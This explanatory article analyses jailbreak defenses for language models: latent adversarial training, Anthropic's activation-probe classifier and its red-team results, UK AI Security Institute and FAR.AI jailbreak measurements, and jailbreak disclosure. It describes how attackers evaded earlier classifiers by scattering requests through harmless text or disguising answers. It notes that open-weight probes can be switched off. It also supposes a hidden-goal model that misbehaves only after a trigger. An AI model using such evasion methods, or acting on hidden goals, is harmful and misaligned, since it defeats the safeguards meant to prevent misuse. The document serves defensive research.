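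| Effect of the conversation | Consequence for the shared direction | Consequence for training |
|---|---|---|
| Weakens the refusal signal but leaves other evidence of harm | Supports it | LAT on whole conversations might help |
| Weakens the refusal signal and hides the other evidence too | Consistent with it | The model has no remaining signal to learn from |
| Leaves the refusal signal strong, but the model complies | Counts against it | Training against a missing signal would miss the attack |

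Li and colleagues did not measure activations, so their results can't distinguish these cases. Ball and colleagues left multi-turn conversations out of their measurements of jailbreak shifts. The LAT model still had a vulnerable direction, since Xie and colleagues disabled most of its refusals by removing a single direction. The multi-turn conversations may have weakened that same direction.

The human study therefore contradicts the claim that targeted LAT, trained on single requests, covers every change text can make to the activations, but it does not contradict the premise of a shared direction. Broader training data might fix the gap in coverage, but nobody appears to have repeated the human test on a model trained with LAT on multi-turn conversations. There is also no comparable human test of ReFAT, which relies more directly on the shared direction.

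### Whether developers use LAT

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have publicly documented using LAT in a commercial model. Sheshadri and colleagues have put their trained models online, including the robust version of Llama-3-8B, but these are research releases. Companies publish only part of their training methods, so some may use LAT without disclosing it.

Google DeepMind discusses LAT in two places in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, its 2025 paper on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, but doesn't say in either that Google trains its own models this way. The section on misuse presents LAT as a general method for making models robust. Since training may never stop every jailbreak, the paper recommends combining such methods with monitoring, restrictions on who can use dangerous capabilities, and security for the model's weights.

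The other passage concerns a model that secretly pursues its own goals and might misbehave only after seeing something developers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. In principle, developers could still search for the activations the model would have if it believed it had seen those factors, and train it to behave well in that state. The search would need limits, because it might otherwise produce activations in which the model believes its developers want the harmful action.

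This use of LAT doesn't depend on jailbreaks sharing a direction. It does face the same problem of choosing which activations to train on.

### A deployed safeguard that reads activations

Anthropic uses activations to detect harmful exchanges. Its first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Attackers got past it by scattering a harmful request through harmless text, or by having the model disguise its answer so that the output looked harmless when read without the question.

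Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a replacement that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It judges the answer together with the question. A linear probe checks every exchange while the model writes. At token $t$, it takes the activations $\psi_t$ from the model's layers and computes a score:

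$$z_t = W^{T}\psi_t + b$$

During training, the researchers average this score over 16 consecutive tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is about −1.4, so a single odd token doesn't trigger the probe. If all 16 tokens score 3, the average is 3, which is consistent evidence of harm. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight.

Each training label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. The researchers therefore give more weight to the tokens where the probe's harm score is highest. The probe can then score a harmless opening as harmless even if the exchange later becomes dangerous.

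If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate language model trained as a classifier also examines the exchange. The system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent. The probe reuses numbers the model has already computed, so the system needs 3.5 percent as much extra computation as the researchers' version of the earlier system.

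Cunningham and colleagues paid outside red-teamers up to $35,000 for jailbreaks that worked on eight target questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer at least six of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table compares four generations of the system.

| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Share of real traffic refused |
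|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with the probe. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no attack got detailed enough answers to all eight questions. This is a strong result for a system facing paid attackers, but it doesn't show that the probe improved robustness. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities. If the two systems were equally robust, a result at least this favorable to the new one would occur about 15 percent of the time.

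The reduction in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their new system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent that the first system's developers reported. Their own version of the first system refused only 0.073 percent of real traffic, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the new one.

The participants in a bounty program may not include the most capable attackers. No one in the program for the system with two classifiers found an attack that made it answer all the program's questions in enough detail, but outside experts did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

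### How detection differs from training the model

LAT changes the model's weights, whereas a probe leaves them unchanged and produces a score that the surrounding system can use to block the answer. With a probe in place, an attacker must get a useful answer from the model and also keep the probe's score low.

A detector can also act on signals that come too late for the model to use. Chua and colleagues, for example, saw such signals recover while a jailbroken model was writing its answer, and a probe that reads them can cut the answer off.

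Cunningham and colleagues also tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. When the probe used activations from every layer, about 1.4 percent of attacks succeeded, and it was less effective with fewer layers. Many jailbreaks therefore leave evidence of harm that a linear probe can detect. This supports the idea of a shared signal, but it does not show that jailbreaks succeed by weakening one direction, because the probe learned to recognize harmful exchanges. The attackers also had not designed those exchanges to evade a probe. In earlier work on similar classifiers, Anthropic cautioned against taking such results at face value before adaptive red-teaming.

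The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, and the system covers only a few subjects. It also protects the model only while the company runs it. Someone with an open model's weights can switch off a probe, whereas the effects of LAT stay in the weights until an attacker edits or retrains them.

Developers could use both a probe and LAT. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* advises that monitoring should ideally fail in different ways from training, because its main purpose is to catch what training missed. The probe and LAT both work on activations, so developers would need to check that the same prompts don't defeat both.

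### How long experts need to find a jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests companies' safeguards by attacking them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the institute's experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. A jailbreak is "universal" here if it works across a range of harmful requests to the same model.

The time needed to jailbreak some systems rose sharply. In tests of two leading models released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier one for biological misuse and more than seven hours for the later one. Part of this roughly fortyfold difference arose because a publicly known weakness was enough to jailbreak the earlier model, while the later one required a new attack.

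Progress was uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies (2025) reported that jailbreaking a model took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. The institute also found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. Ability explained about 10 percent of the variation in resistance.

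The institute credits the improvement to several changes, including OpenAI's safety training, Anthropic's classifiers and faster repair of known jailbreaks, but it doesn't mention LAT. Because these safeguards act together, readers can't tell from the seven-hour figure how much each one contributed. The published comparison also doesn't name the two models, so outsiders can't match the times to particular defenses.

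More recent tests have focused on cyberattacks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the model's safeguards as the company's strongest to date. According to The Decoder, the institute's experts developed a universal cyber jailbreak for the model in six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acted over several turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version.

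Six hours is close to the 2025 figure, but the subject, the model and the safeguards differ, so the two numbers don't establish a trend. Expert time may also become a less useful measure, because in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The research organization FAR.AI measures how much money a jailbreak costs an attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reported tests of whether four leading models would help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold among the four models.

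A model that passes one group's tests may still fail another's. The security company Penligent reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation, the UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed those jailbreaks before release, which may partly explain why FAR.AI found none. The institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

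### Jailbreaks that nobody reports

Public results include only the jailbreaks that someone finds and discloses. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, published in AI Frontiers, argues that outside researchers need better ways to report jailbreaks to companies. Research involving one of its writers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. People who want to misuse a model have even less reason to report a working jailbreak, since the company would block it.

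Companies also see attacks that the public doesn't. A lack of published jailbreaks for a commercial system may therefore mean that the system is robust, that few capable people have tested it, or that those who broke it didn't publish their attacks.
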